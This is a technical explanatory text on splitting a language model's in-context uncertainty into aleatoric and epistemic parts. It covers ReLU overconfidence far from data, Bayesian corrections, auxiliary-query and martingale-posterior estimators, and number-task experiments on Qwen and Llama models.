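With yes-or-no answers, total uncertainty can fall as the query moves away from the examples. Logistic regression assumes that the probability of "yes" is

P(yes | x, w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx))

At x = 0, the boundary between the two answers, the probability of each answer is 50% for every slope w. Far from the boundary, it is close to 0 or 1 for every slope except zero. The answer is then nearly certain under each possible task, so there is almost no aleatoric uncertainty, and only the sign of the slope determines which answer is likely. Suppose the examples so far have left a forecaster 90% sure that w is 1, with a 10% chance that it is −1.

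| Query x | Forecast for "yes" | Total (nats) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.623 | 0.582 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.401 | 0.191 | 0.210 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.325 | under 0.001 | 0.325 |

Between x = 0 and x = 10, total uncertainty falls by half, while the epistemic part rises from zero to about 0.33 nats. The output probabilities alone would wrongly suggest that the forecaster knows more about the query at x = 10 than about the one at x = 0. If further examples near the boundary settle the sign of the slope, the epistemic part and the rest of the uncertainty both vanish at x = 10, and the forecaster becomes almost certain about a region where it has seen no examples.

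Whether this certainty is justified depends on the subject. Someone who has seen water freeze just below 0 °C and melt just above it can be sure water is frozen at −50 °C. But a gardener who has seen more seedlings survive at 20 °C than at 10 °C shouldn't conclude that they will survive at 60 °C. Logistic regression treats the two cases alike because it assumes an effect never reverses, and it can make confident errors when that assumption is wrong.

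There is therefore no single correct curve of uncertainty against distance from the examples. Epistemic variance can grow without limit, level off or repeat, and epistemic entropy can settle at any value between zero and 0.69 nats for a yes-or-no question. We can call a language model's uncertainty about a far query too low or too high only after stating what the model is entitled to assume about the function. For example, if the prompt specifies that the function is a straight line, uncertainty at the far query should keep falling as examples accumulate elsewhere, but if it specifies only that the function is smooth, that uncertainty may correctly stay at its initial level.

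### Why ordinary neural networks become confident far away

Many ordinary neural networks behave like the forecaster that has settled the sign of the slope, whether or not the data justify it. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. A straight line leading outwards eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score of each class changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, so the probability of one class approaches 1. This holds in almost every direction, provided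 that no two classes have scores that change in exactly the same way.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant. It doesn't help here because the gap between the scores still grows without limit, so the network reaches the same confidence only a little further out. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because their pixel values have a fixed range, but Hein and colleagues note that the technique can still produce confident errors on them.

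Hein and colleagues consider low confidence far from the data a minimal requirement for any classifier, and show that networks built from RBF units meet it. For the water at −50 °C, such a classifier would be far too cautious. The requirement makes more sense for a network trained to recognize handwritten digits and then given a picture of a shoe, because nothing it has learned should carry over. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes a similar distinction for numerical predictions. It cites a proof that ReLU networks become linear in every direction away from the origin. With sufficiently diverse training data, they can therefore extrapolate linear functions, but not most nonlinear ones.

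### A partial Bayesian remedy

Ordinary training keeps one set of weights, so there are no rival slopes left to disagree. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a normal distribution over the weights and averaged the resulting predictions. For a yes-or-no classifier, the averaged confidence is approximately the logistic function of the absolute value of

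z(x) = m(x) / √(1 + (π/8) v(x))

where m(x) is the score from the average weights and v(x) is the variance of the score. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance and v in proportion to its square. The numerator and denominator then grow at the same rate, so z levels off and confidence stays below 1. It is enough to treat only the last layer of the network in this way. The correction also leaves the boundary between the two answers where it was, so it costs no accuracy.

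The limit is below 1 because the sign of the slope is still uncertain. With one input variable, a slope whose mean is 1.28 standard deviations above zero has a 10% chance of being negative. The exact confidence far from the data is therefore 0.90, and the formula gives 0.89. But if the mean is four standard deviations above zero, the formula gives more than 0.99, so a limit below 1 may barely restrict confidence. Increasing the prior variance of the weights would lower the limit, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that this also makes the network underconfident near its training data.

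In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) attribute the remaining confidence to the finite number of ReLUs. Each ReLU lets the function bend at one place, and beyond the last bend the function must continue in a straight line. They add a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLUs spread over all distances. The variance then grows with the cube of distance, z shrinks to zero, and the forecast returns to equal probabilities for all classes. The addition barely changes predictions near the data, and users can apply it to a Bayesian network after training. It changes the model's assumptions about the function by allowing bends at any distance. Under the assumptions of logistic regression, it would make the forecast worse.

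D'Angelo and Henning asked whether better Bayesian computation alone would make networks uncertain far from their data. Infinitely wide Bayesian neural networks become Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty can be calculated exactly. For common ReLU networks, the exact epistemic uncertainty still didn't follow the density of the data, and networks of ordinary width behaved similarly. After learning from images of handwritten digits, the Gaussian process was more certain about one picture of clothing than about one of the test digits. That pair was the most extreme they could find, so it shows that such reversals can happen but doesn't show how often they do. Networks with a cosine in place of the ReLU behaved much like the RBF kernel on small problems, which again suggests that the difference comes from the assumptions.

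More recent work suggests the problem remains. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods on three synthetic classification datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test data, but none of the four based on neural networks consistently showed higher uncertainty where training data were lacking. Good calibration is weak evidence of reliable uncertainty in those regions, because the usual scores average over test points that mostly lie near the training data. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends Hein and colleagues' analysis to networks that predict from a set of examples. The theory concerns the limit as time goes to infinity, but the predictions had reached their limiting form only a few years beyond the examples.

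In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) argues that larger models and datasets reduce overconfidence without removing its cause, and that Bayesian methods still require too much computation for wide use. Miani's alternative requires less computation. It varies the weights only in directions that leave the network's predictions on its training data unchanged, at least for small changes. If these variations produce different answers to a new input, the training data didn't determine the answer.

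These results only partly apply to in-context learners. Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover transformers, whose output isn't piecewise linear because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Also, a distribution over a transformer's weights represents uncertainty about the network given the training data, whereas p(θ | D) represents epistemic uncertainty about the task given the examples in the prompt. Unlimited training data could eliminate the first without reducing the second.

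A transformer could in principle learn the right uncertainty for far queries if its training included them, but training usually doesn't. In Garg and colleagues' training, queries and examples came from the same normal distribution, so a query ten times the usual size practically never occurred. Two networks could therefore match the ideal forecaster equally well throughout training and still differ greatly in their uncertainty about far queries.

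## How the two parts are estimated from a model's outputs

The formulas for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both average over p(θ | D), the probabilities of the possible tasks given the examples. A language model takes in tokens and returns probabilities for the next one, so we can't sample from p(θ | D). We also can't separate the two parts using a single prediction, as the fair coin and the mixed bag showed. Every estimator therefore needs extra predictions, obtained by changing the prompt or intervening inside the network, and an assumption that links them to θ.

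### When a hidden task exists

The usual assumption is that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not change their joint probability. Flips of a coin from the mixed bag are exchangeable. Each ordering of two heads and a tail has probability 0.045, because the order of the flips carries no information about the coin.

Conversely, by de Finetti's theorem, if a sequence can continue forever and is exchangeable at every length, there is some θ, with a prior, that makes the items independent once θ is fixed. For example, suppose an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and we repeatedly draw a ball and put it back with another of the same color. The sequence red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so does blue, red, red. The description contains no hidden quantity, but the draws have the same probabilities as flips of a coin whose bias is equally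 likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A forecaster who only counts balls therefore has a definite epistemic uncertainty, 0.193 nats before the first draw.

A language model with exchangeable predictions would also have a θ, although Jayasekera and colleagues note that no one could say what form it takes or how many numbers it contains.

Exchangeability requires predictions to ignore the order of the examples already in the prompt. It also implies the martingale property, that adding the model's own generated examples leaves its prediction unchanged on average. A forecaster can satisfy the martingale property and still depend on order. Suppose it gives heads a 50% chance at first and moves halfway toward each outcome it sees. Its next forecast is 75% or 25% with equal probability, so the average is still 50%, and the average is likewise unchanged from any other starting point. But heads then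 tails leaves the forecast at 37.5%, while tails then heads leaves it at 62.5%, and no θ could produce both forecasts. Falck and colleagues cite a weaker guarantee, that the martingale property brings future data closer to exchangeability as the number of observed examples grows.

Language models violate the order condition because their predictions depend on token positions. In the drug trial that Falck and colleagues describe, a model that fills in the 50 missing patients could make different predictions if it starts with patient 100 instead of patient 51. Strictly speaking, such a model has no θ, so neither part of its uncertainty is defined. At best, the estimates describe a Bayesian forecaster that behaves much like the model.

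### Adding a question that the model answers itself

Jayasekera and colleagues avoid sampling θ in their variational uncertainty decomposition by using an auxiliary query, an extra input that the model answers itself. They add this input and its answer to the prompt as another example, then measure how much more certain the model becomes about the original query. The answer contains no new information about the world, but it fits some tasks better than others, much as a real example would.

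Before any flips of a coin from the mixed bag, total uncertainty about the next flip is 0.693 nats. The auxiliary query is for another flip of the same coin, and an ideal forecaster answers heads or tails with equal probability. Either answer raises the forecast for that side to 82%, which has an entropy of 0.471 nats. The method therefore estimates aleatoric uncertainty as 0.471 nats and epistemic uncertainty as the remaining 0.222. The true values are 0.325 and 0.368, so the estimate includes about 60% of the epistemic part. With two auxiliary flips, the estimates improve to 0.408 and 0.285.

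For a language model choosing among a few possible answers, the procedure is:

1. Put the examples in several random orders, ask the original query each time, and average the predictions. The entropy of this average is the total uncertainty.
2. Choose an auxiliary query z and obtain the model's probabilities for its possible answers u, again averaging over orders.
3. For each u, add the pair (z, u) to the examples, repeat the shuffling, and compute the entropy of the new prediction for the original query.
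4. Average these entropies, weighting each one by the probability that the model gave to u.
5. Average the new predictions with the same weights, and discard z if the result is too far from the original prediction.
6. Repeat with other auxiliary queries. The lowest remaining average from step 4 is the aleatoric estimate, unless the total uncertainty is lower still. The epistemic estimate is the total minus this number.

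Shuffling in step 1 makes the predictions depend less on order. Step 5 is a short version of the martingale test. It measures how much the two predictions differ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when they are identical.

Jayasekera and colleagues use only one auxiliary query at a time to keep the search manageable. For numerical inputs they usually get candidates by making small random changes to the original query, and for questions in words they have another language model rephrase it. Even so, splitting the uncertainty about a single query takes 460 predictions with 15 candidate queries, two possible answers and ten random orders.

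Numerical answers need a further approximation. A number can span several tokens, so its probability takes a lot of computation to calculate. Jayasekera and colleagues instead sample one answer for each ordering, reduce the influence of extreme values, and fit a normal distribution to the samples. If the samples were split about evenly between 6 and 9, as in the doubling and squaring example, the fitted distribution would have a single peak near 7.5, which neither task supports.

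### Why the estimate is a bound

For an exact Bayesian forecaster, the estimate in step 4 always lies between the total uncertainty and the true aleatoric part:

H[y | x, D] ≥ E[ H[y | x, z, u, D] ] ≥ E[ H[y | x, θ] ]

The first inequality holds because adding the pair (z, u), like adding another example, cannot raise total uncertainty on average.

The second inequality comes from conditioning the forecaster's prediction on θ as well as u. By the same argument, this cannot raise the average entropy. Given θ, neither u nor the examples help predict y, so the remaining entropy is H[y | x, θ], averaged over θ. Each u changes the posterior over θ, but because u is drawn from the forecaster's own predictions, the posterior averaged over u is still p(θ | D). The right-hand side is therefore the aleatoric part for the original prompt.

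The aleatoric estimate is never too low, so subtracting it from the total gives an epistemic estimate that is never too high. Because this holds for every auxiliary query, the lowest aleatoric estimate is the most accurate, which is why step 6 takes the minimum. The proof for variance has the same structure.

Jayasekera and colleagues also derive the size of the error, which equals the epistemic uncertainty that would remain, on average, after the forecaster saw the answer to the auxiliary query. The split would be exact if that answer removed all uncertainty about the task.

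### How large the bias is

The error has a simple form for a Gaussian process when the auxiliary query repeats the original one. Let v be the epistemic variance at the query and σ² the noise variance. The method then overestimates aleatoric uncertainty, and underestimates epistemic uncertainty, by

½ ln( 2 − σ² / (v + σ²) )

Close to the examples, v is small, so the fraction is nearly 1 and the error is near zero. Where v is large, the fraction approaches 0 and the error approaches ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 nats. This is the limit because one noisy answer can reduce even a very large epistemic variance only to about σ², and an epistemic variance equal to the noise variance contributes exactly ½ ln 2 nats.

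Jayasekera and colleagues conclude that the epistemic estimate is good near the data. The absolute error is small there, but so is the quantity being estimated. The same formula applies to the noisy readings of an unknown number, where the prior and noise variances are both 1.

| Examples n | True epistemic (nats) | Estimated epistemic | True aleatoric | Estimated aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
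| 0 | 0.347 | 0.144 | 1.419 | 1.622 |
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.059 | 1.419 | 1.563 |
| 9 | 0.048 | 0.004 | 1.419 | 1.462 |
| 99 | 0.005 | under 0.001 | 1.419 | 1.424 |

The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty falls by 0.2 nats as examples accumulate, even though the noise never changes. The estimator alone can therefore produce an apparent fall in aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic estimate also shrinks too quickly, at a rate of about 1/(2n²) instead of 1/(2n), and after nine examples it misses more than 90% of the true value.

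In this task, the epistemic estimate is exactly the amount by which one more example would reduce total uncertainty. With no examples, it is 0.347 − 0.203 = 0.144. This is the single-example case of the quantity that *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes to measure, except that here the forecaster supplies the example itself. The estimate is a better measure of how much the next example would help than of how much is left to learn.

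The bias matters for experiments that vary n. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the task of telling apart points from two interlocking crescents. The estimates of both parts fell as the number of examples rose from 0 to 50. The bias would make the aleatoric estimate fall somewhat even if the aleatoric part itself stayed constant. The models may also have expected noisier labels at first, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

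The bias also exaggerates the contrast between near and far queries. For the straight line through the origin with nine examples, true epistemic uncertainty is 0.048 nats at x = 1 and 1.20 at x = 10, a ratio of about 25. Repeating the query gives estimates of 0.004 and 0.88, a ratio of about 210. The same happens with yes-or-no answers. For the forecaster that is 90% sure its slope is 1 rather than −1, repeating the query at x = 1 recovers only 0.004 of the 0.041 nats of epistemic uncertainty, because one noisy answer gives little information about the slope. At x = 10, one answer is nearly enough to identify the slope, so the method recovers almost all of the 0.325 nats.

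A different auxiliary query can give a much better estimate. To split the uncertainty at x = 1, we could ask the forecaster about x = 10. The answer would determine the slope and so recover nearly all of the 0.041 nats. For linear regression, Jayasekera and colleagues prove that enough auxiliary queries, placed far enough out in the right directions, remove the bias completely. This works only if the forecaster assumes a line. Under the local kernel, an answer at x = 10 would provide almost no information about x = 1. In Jayasekera and colleagues' tests on language models, small changes to the query worked best for numerical inputs, while randomly drawn auxiliary queries gave unstable estimates far from the examples.

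### How the bound can fail

The guarantee applies to an exact Bayesian forecaster, and a language model may violate it by copying answers from the prompt. Suppose a prompt describes a fair coin, and the auxiliary query repeats the original question. A model that copies might give heads a probability of 99% after the answer "heads" and tails 99% after "tails". Each of these predictions has an entropy of 0.056 nats, so the method would attribute almost all the uncertainty to ignorance, even though the true aleatoric part is 0.693 nats.

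The filter in step 5 wouldn't catch this error. The two new predictions average to 50%, which is exactly the original forecast. Jayasekera and colleagues acknowledge that passing the filter is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian behavior. (Copying would be correct if every question had one fixed answer, as in a quiz. The numbers alone don't show which kind of question the model takes it to be.)

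The filter is also lenient by design. Its threshold is the distance of the candidate at a chosen rank, rather than a fixed distance, so enough candidates always pass. It can remove the worst auxiliary queries, but the rest may still not be acceptable. When Jayasekera and colleagues repeat the query, they have only one candidate, so they omit the filter. Yet repetition gave the lowest aleatoric estimates on both of the Qwen2.5 models they tested. On one of those models and on Llama-3.1-8B, it also changed the average prediction more than any other choice did. A low estimate may therefore reflect a tighter bound or less Bayesian behavior.

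Taking the minimum also causes a problem when the entropies are uncertain. With numerical answers, each entropy is estimated from a few samples, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that is too low by chance. This error lowers the aleatoric estimate while the bias in the proof raises it, so in practice the result isn't strictly an upper or lower bound.

### Simulating a long future

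A martingale posterior takes the same idea further by having the model generate a long series of additional examples. With the urn, we could simulate thousands more draws. The share of red balls would settle at some value in each simulation, and over many simulations those values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. This spread is the forecaster's uncertainty about the task. For a coin known to be fair, the share of heads would settle at one half in every simulation.

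Falck and colleagues explain that this works because predictions that satisfy the martingale property converge as the generated data accumulate, and the average of the possible limits equals the current prediction. Each limit can therefore serve as one θ. Averaging the entropies of the limits gives the aleatoric part, and subtracting that average from the total gives the epistemic part.

A real simulation has to stop somewhere, and a language model's predictions may not have settled by then. One solution is to fit a simpler statistical model, called a proxy, to the original and generated examples together, and let its parameters stand in for θ. The user has to choose the proxy. Jayasekera and colleagues compared four, all for yes-or-no answers. Three were logistic regressions that used the inputs alone, their squares as well, or their squares and cubes. The fourth used an RBF kernel. They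 then measured how far the total uncertainty under each proxy lay from the total uncertainty in the language model's own predictions. These are the distances for Qwen2.5-14B, where zero would be a perfect match:

| Proxy | Data from a logistic regression | Two crescents |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| With squares | 3.62 | 2.80 |
| With squares and cubes | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| RBF kernel | 7.82 | 1.53 |

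The kernel was by far the worst choice for one dataset and the best for the other, and this reversal also occurred with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Knowing the true rule didn't identify the best proxy either. On the first dataset, the cubic proxy matched all three language models more closely, even though a linear logistic regression had generated the data.

We can check only total uncertainty this way. A proxy that matched it perfectly could still split it incorrectly. Jayasekera and colleagues add that even for a perfectly exchangeable model, the proxy's parameters and θ are different quantities, and nobody has worked out how far apart the resulting estimates may be. Their own method has a known error formula, at least in theory.

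Generating only one auxiliary answer leaves much of the epistemic uncertainty unresolved, which produces the bias described above. A long simulation would resolve that uncertainty, but language models' predictions often drift over long stretches of generated data, and the drift then counts as uncertainty about the task or shifts the limits. A long simulation is also slow, because each new example depends on the ones before it.

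### Intervening inside the network

Chung and colleagues try to read the task from the network's internal activity instead. Their method builds on function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A transformer contains many attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For a given task, a small set of heads produces similar activity across many prompts. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average activity over those prompts. Adding it to the network's internal state while the network reads a prompt without examples tends to make the network perform the task.

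To find the important heads, Chung and colleagues give the model prompts with scrambled labels. They replace one head's activity with its average from correctly labeled prompts and record how much this restores the right answer. They keep the 20 heads with the largest effects. For each new prompt, they add up the activity of those heads at the last token and call the sum a self-function vector. They add this vector back into the network about a third of the way through its layers. The entropy of the resulting prediction is their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and they subtract it from the total uncertainty to get the epistemic part.

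This treats the vector as a sample of θ, so adding it gives a prediction for a known task. The Bayesian formula averages over many such samples, but Chung and colleagues use only one vector per prompt. To justify using one, they compared the resulting estimates with those from averaging over up to 50 vectors, each made from a random selection of the same heads. The estimates differed by 0.042 with one random vector and by 0.024 with 50, compared with an average estimate of 1.30.

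The agreement shows that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of heads, but not that the vectors are samples from p(θ | D), because they all come from the same prompt and may carry the same mixture of possible tasks. For a coin from the mixed bag, a sample of θ would represent either the 90% coin or the 10% coin, and the entropy would be 0.325 nats. A vector that represented "one of the two, equally likely" would leave the entropy at 0.693 nats. The method doesn't determine which of these happens. Adding the vector also isn't guaranteed to lower the entropy, so the epistemic estimate can be negative. Chung and colleagues describe the link to posterior sampling as indirect, and say the number of heads and the layer need tuning for each model.

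The method was tested by changing prompts in ways that should affect only one part of the uncertainty. Flipping the labels of some examples should raise the aleatoric part. The self-function estimate had a higher rank correlation with the share of flipped labels than total entropy did in 16 of the 25 combinations of five models and five datasets. On multiple-choice questions about word meanings, the correlations for LLaMA2-70B were 0.80 for the self-function estimate and 0.73 for total entropy, but for LLaMA2-7B they were 0.17 and 0.18.

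Chung and colleagues rephrased queries and inserted stray characters, without altering the meaning, to change the epistemic part. A good aleatoric estimate should stay level under these changes. In all five models, the aleatoric estimate's correlation with the amount of corruption was closer to zero than total entropy's, but by less than 0.07 each time. For Qwen2.5-7B the correlations were 0.289 and 0.295, so the aleatoric estimate responded almost as much as total entropy. These tests are some evidence that the intervention isolates noise a little better than total entropy does. They are weak evidence about the epistemic part, because Chung and colleagues did not check whether the epistemic estimate rose.

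### Other quantities with the same names

All the methods so far aim to estimate uncertainty about the latent task, given one prompt. Other researchers use the same two terms for something else. They often use the same formula, subtracting the average entropy of the predictions from the entropy of the average prediction, but something different varies between the predictions.

| What varies | What the difference measures | What would reduce it |
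|---|---|---|
| The latent task, given one prompt | Doubt about which task produced the examples | More examples in the prompt |
| The network's weights, given its training data | Doubt about which network fits the training data | More training data |
| The set of examples in the prompt | How much the answer depends on which examples the user happened to pick | Larger sets of examples |

Uncertainty over weights can be zero even when uncertainty about the task is large. Suppose we train ten transformers on coins from the mixed bag, and all ten learn the ideal forecast. With no flips in the prompt, they all predict 50%, so their predictions don't differ, even though nothing in the prompt indicates which coin was drawn. If we measured epistemic uncertainty by the differences between their predictions, we would count the 0.368 nats of epistemic uncertainty about the coin as aleatoric.

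In *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept the query fixed and drew several sets of examples from a dataset. For each set, they had the model generate answers by beam search, which kept the ten most probable continuations, and collected the probabilities of the possible labels. They call the average entropy across the sets epistemic uncertainty and the disagreement between the sets aleatoric uncertainty, which reverses the usual Bayesian names.

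Ling and colleagues labeled the two parts by where the uncertainty comes from. They call the effect of changing the examples aleatoric and attribute the rest, which they call epistemic, to the model's weights and settings. This follows how researchers often associate aleatoric uncertainty with data and epistemic uncertainty with the model. Their derivation includes a probability distribution over the weights, but in practice they keep the weights fixed and use beam search instead.

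*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) objects that these labels contradict the definitions. Ling and colleagues call uncertainty epistemic, which is supposed to mean reducible, if it persists whichever examples the user supplies, and aleatoric, which is supposed to mean irreducible, if a better choice of examples would remove it. Jayasekera and colleagues also regard the labels as reversed, so they did not use the method as a baseline.

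Swapping the labels would not fully solve the problem. Each entropy in the average comes from a prediction based on one set of examples, so it measures the total uncertainty for that prompt, including uncertainty about the task. The disagreement between sets can also be small when epistemic uncertainty is highest. Suppose a forecaster estimates a number from noisy readings, and the epistemic variance after 0, 1, 9 and 99 readings is 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. If we hold the number fixed and draw many sets of readings, the variance of the predictions between sets is 0, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.0099. The first value is 0 because sets with no readings are identical and give the same prediction. The two variances are nearly equal only for long prompts.

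This also changes what the experiments show. Ling and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 on five classification datasets, with two ways of choosing examples. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the average entropy separated wrong answers from right ones better than the disagreement did. They also gave LLaMA-2-13B questions about emotions with examples from an unrelated grammar task. The average entropy separated these prompts from ordinary ones with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the disagreement scored 0.61. The average entropy is labeled epistemic uncertainty but is better described as average total uncertainty, so these results don't show that epistemic uncertainty is a good detector of unsuitable examples. It's no surprise that a model is less certain when its examples come from the wrong task.

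The same dispute arises over ambiguous questions. Hou and colleagues (2024) had a language model generate possible clarifications of a question, and measured how much its answers varied across them. They called this variation aleatoric uncertainty because the ambiguity lies in the input. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is reducible, because the user could resolve the ambiguity by answering a clarifying question.

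Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose calling uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment would reduce it, whether by adding examples, rewording the prompt or asking the user. Uncertainty about a coin toss is then aleatoric for an ordinary bettor but epistemic for someone who can measure the coin's motion. This definition is useful because researchers must state what they varied, but it is hard to apply to language models. The formula takes the entropy without extra context and subtracts the average entropy with it. The result is a mutual information only if the prediction without the extra context equals the average of the predictions with it. This is not guaranteed for language models, so the result can be negative. Ling and colleagues avoid negative values by replacing the first term with the entropy of the averaged prediction.

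Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also suggest choosing, for each query, the examples that most lower the entropy of the answer. This is riskier than measuring an average reduction because it favors confident answers whether or not they are right. Examples that all had the same label could make a model very confident in that label, and would score well for every query.

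## What language models do on number tasks

On number tasks, researchers write the rule themselves, so they know how noisy the answers are and can compare an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty with the true value. They can rarely do this for questions in words. The comparison matters because an estimate can move in the right direction and still be far from the true value.

### More examples of a yes-or-no rule

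The most direct test comes from Jayasekera and colleagues, who applied their auxiliary-query method to a logistic regression with one input. The label is 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(0.25x − 0.5)))

and 0 otherwise. The inputs in the prompt came from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 3. The prompt listed inputs and labels as plain text and did not describe the rule. The queries were two inputs near the examples, 0 and 5, and five further out, at −15, −10, −5, 10 and 15. Because a single set of examples can be misleading, they averaged the results over 10 random datasets at each prompt length. For each query they tried 15 auxiliary queries, most of them within about 0.3 of the original.

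The experiment used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B, released in September 2024, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, released in July 2024. On Qwen2.5-14B, epistemic uncertainty fell at all seven queries as examples accumulated. It fell fastest at the two near queries, x = 0 and x = 5, and stayed highest at the five far ones. Aleatoric uncertainty was roughly stable, apart from a small early rise at the near queries, and was highest at x = 0.

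This is the pattern one would hope for, but the query at −5 is only 2.2 standard deviations from the mean input. About one dataset in five contains an input below −5 when there are 15 examples, and about two in three do when there are 75, so a long prompt often covers that query. The queries at −10 and below and at 10 and above are much better tests of what happens outside the range of the examples.

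### Comparing the noise estimates with the truth

The formula for the labels gives the true aleatoric uncertainty at each query.

| Query x | Distance from the mean input (standard deviations) | Probability of label 1 | True aleatoric uncertainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 5.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| −10 | 3.8 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| −5 | 2.2 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
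| 10 | 2.8 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

Jayasekera and colleagues place the boundary between the labels at x = 0, but with their coefficients it falls at x = 2. This error matters little because 0 is still the noisiest of the seven queries.

The far queries are a bigger problem. Jayasekera and colleagues describe the aleatoric estimates for them as stable and slightly lower than those for near queries, but the true value falls much further, to a quarter of its x = 0 value at x = 15 and to a ninth at x = −15. An estimate only slightly below 0.66 nats would be several times too high at either point.

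Some of that excess should come from the method, which can overstate but never understate the aleatoric uncertainty of an exact Bayesian forecaster. With 15 examples, the standard error of the slope is about 0.2, nearly as large as the slope itself, so around one dataset in nine would give a slope with the wrong sign. At x = 15, the true log-odds of label 1 are 3.25, with a standard error of about 2.8 after 15 examples and about 1.25 after 75. To estimate roughly how much the method adds, we can assume a forecaster that uses the right kind of rule and whose beliefs about the log-odds are normal, with the correct mean and these standard errors as standard deviations. Repeating the query as the auxiliary query would then give the following estimates.

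| Examples, query at x = 15 | Forecaster's aleatoric part | Forecaster's epistemic part | Estimated aleatoric | Estimated epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 75 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 | under 0.01 |

With 15 examples, an aleatoric estimate more than twice the true value of 0.16 would not be surprising, but it should fall by about a third with 75 examples. If a language model's estimate stays high, the method's bias probably isn't the whole explanation. The model may be treating labels as noisy however far out the query is. That assumption isn't unreasonable when the examples are the only information about the rule, but it is wrong for logistic regression.

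Either way, when there are few examples and the query is far from them, the method labels much of the model's epistemic uncertainty as noise. A user who trusted this split between uncertainty and noise would see less reason to collect more data there, even though it would help. The method's ranking of queries by epistemic uncertainty is more believable than the amounts it assigns to them.

Jayasekera and colleagues attribute the early rise in aleatoric uncertainty near the examples to underfitting, but an ideal forecaster could produce the same rise. With little data, it has to allow for steep slopes, under which most labels are nearly certain. As examples rule those slopes out, its estimate of the noise rises towards 0.66 nats, just as the estimate for a fair coin rose with balanced flips. A level curve elsewhere also doesn't show that the average behaves as the theorem predicts, because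 all 10 datasets at each length came from one rule, and the theorem averages over many rules.

### Lines, gaps and crescents

For numerical answers, Jayasekera and colleagues used data from a straight line with slope −1 and intercept 3, plus noise with a standard deviation of 2 everywhere. The inputs had mean 1 and standard deviation 2. They averaged results over three datasets of 15 examples and queried the models at inputs from −15 to 15. Estimated epistemic uncertainty rose with distance from the examples, while the aleatoric estimate barely changed. They took the steady aleatoric estimate as a sign that the models had recognized the constant noise.

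An aleatoric estimate that stayed perfectly level across x would be a little suspicious. For a forecaster that assumes a straight line and has no strong prior, 15 examples leave an epistemic variance of about 0.3 at x = 1 and 13 at x = 15, compared with a noise variance of 4. One auxiliary answer at x = 15 can't remove all of that epistemic variance, so repeating the query should give an aleatoric estimate of about 2.14 nats at x = 1 and 2.40 at x = 15. If the estimate is flatter than this, either the model's initial uncertainty about the line was too low, or its prediction moved too far towards the auxiliary answer.

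In the next dataset, the noise varied with the input. The inputs fell into three clusters, centered at −7, −1 and 5, with gaps between them. In the two left-hand clusters, the points lay close to the same rising line, with a noise setting of 0.1. In the right-hand cluster, the line was flat and the noise setting was 2. Given a single sample of 30 examples, the models gave higher aleatoric estimates in the noisy right-hand cluster than in the other two.

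This is harder than recognizing constant noise, because the model has to use nearby examples to estimate the noise at each query. But the result is weaker evidence about the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty would also be higher around x = 5, so a method that labeled most of the total as aleatoric would pass too. The gap between −7 and −1 is more informative about the model's assumptions. The clusters on either side lie on the same line, so a forecaster that assumes straight lines should be fairly confident in the gap, while one that assumes only smoothness should not be. Estimated epistemic uncertainty rose away from the examples, which is closer to what a forecaster that assumes only smoothness would produce.

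The confusion between noise and ignorance is easier to see in the task with two interlocking crescents. Each point has two coordinates and is labeled by the crescent it came from. Given 30 examples, the models' aleatoric estimates were high along the boundary between the crescents, and their epistemic estimates were high in empty regions. Jayasekera and colleagues interpret this as a correct separation of the two kinds of uncertainty.

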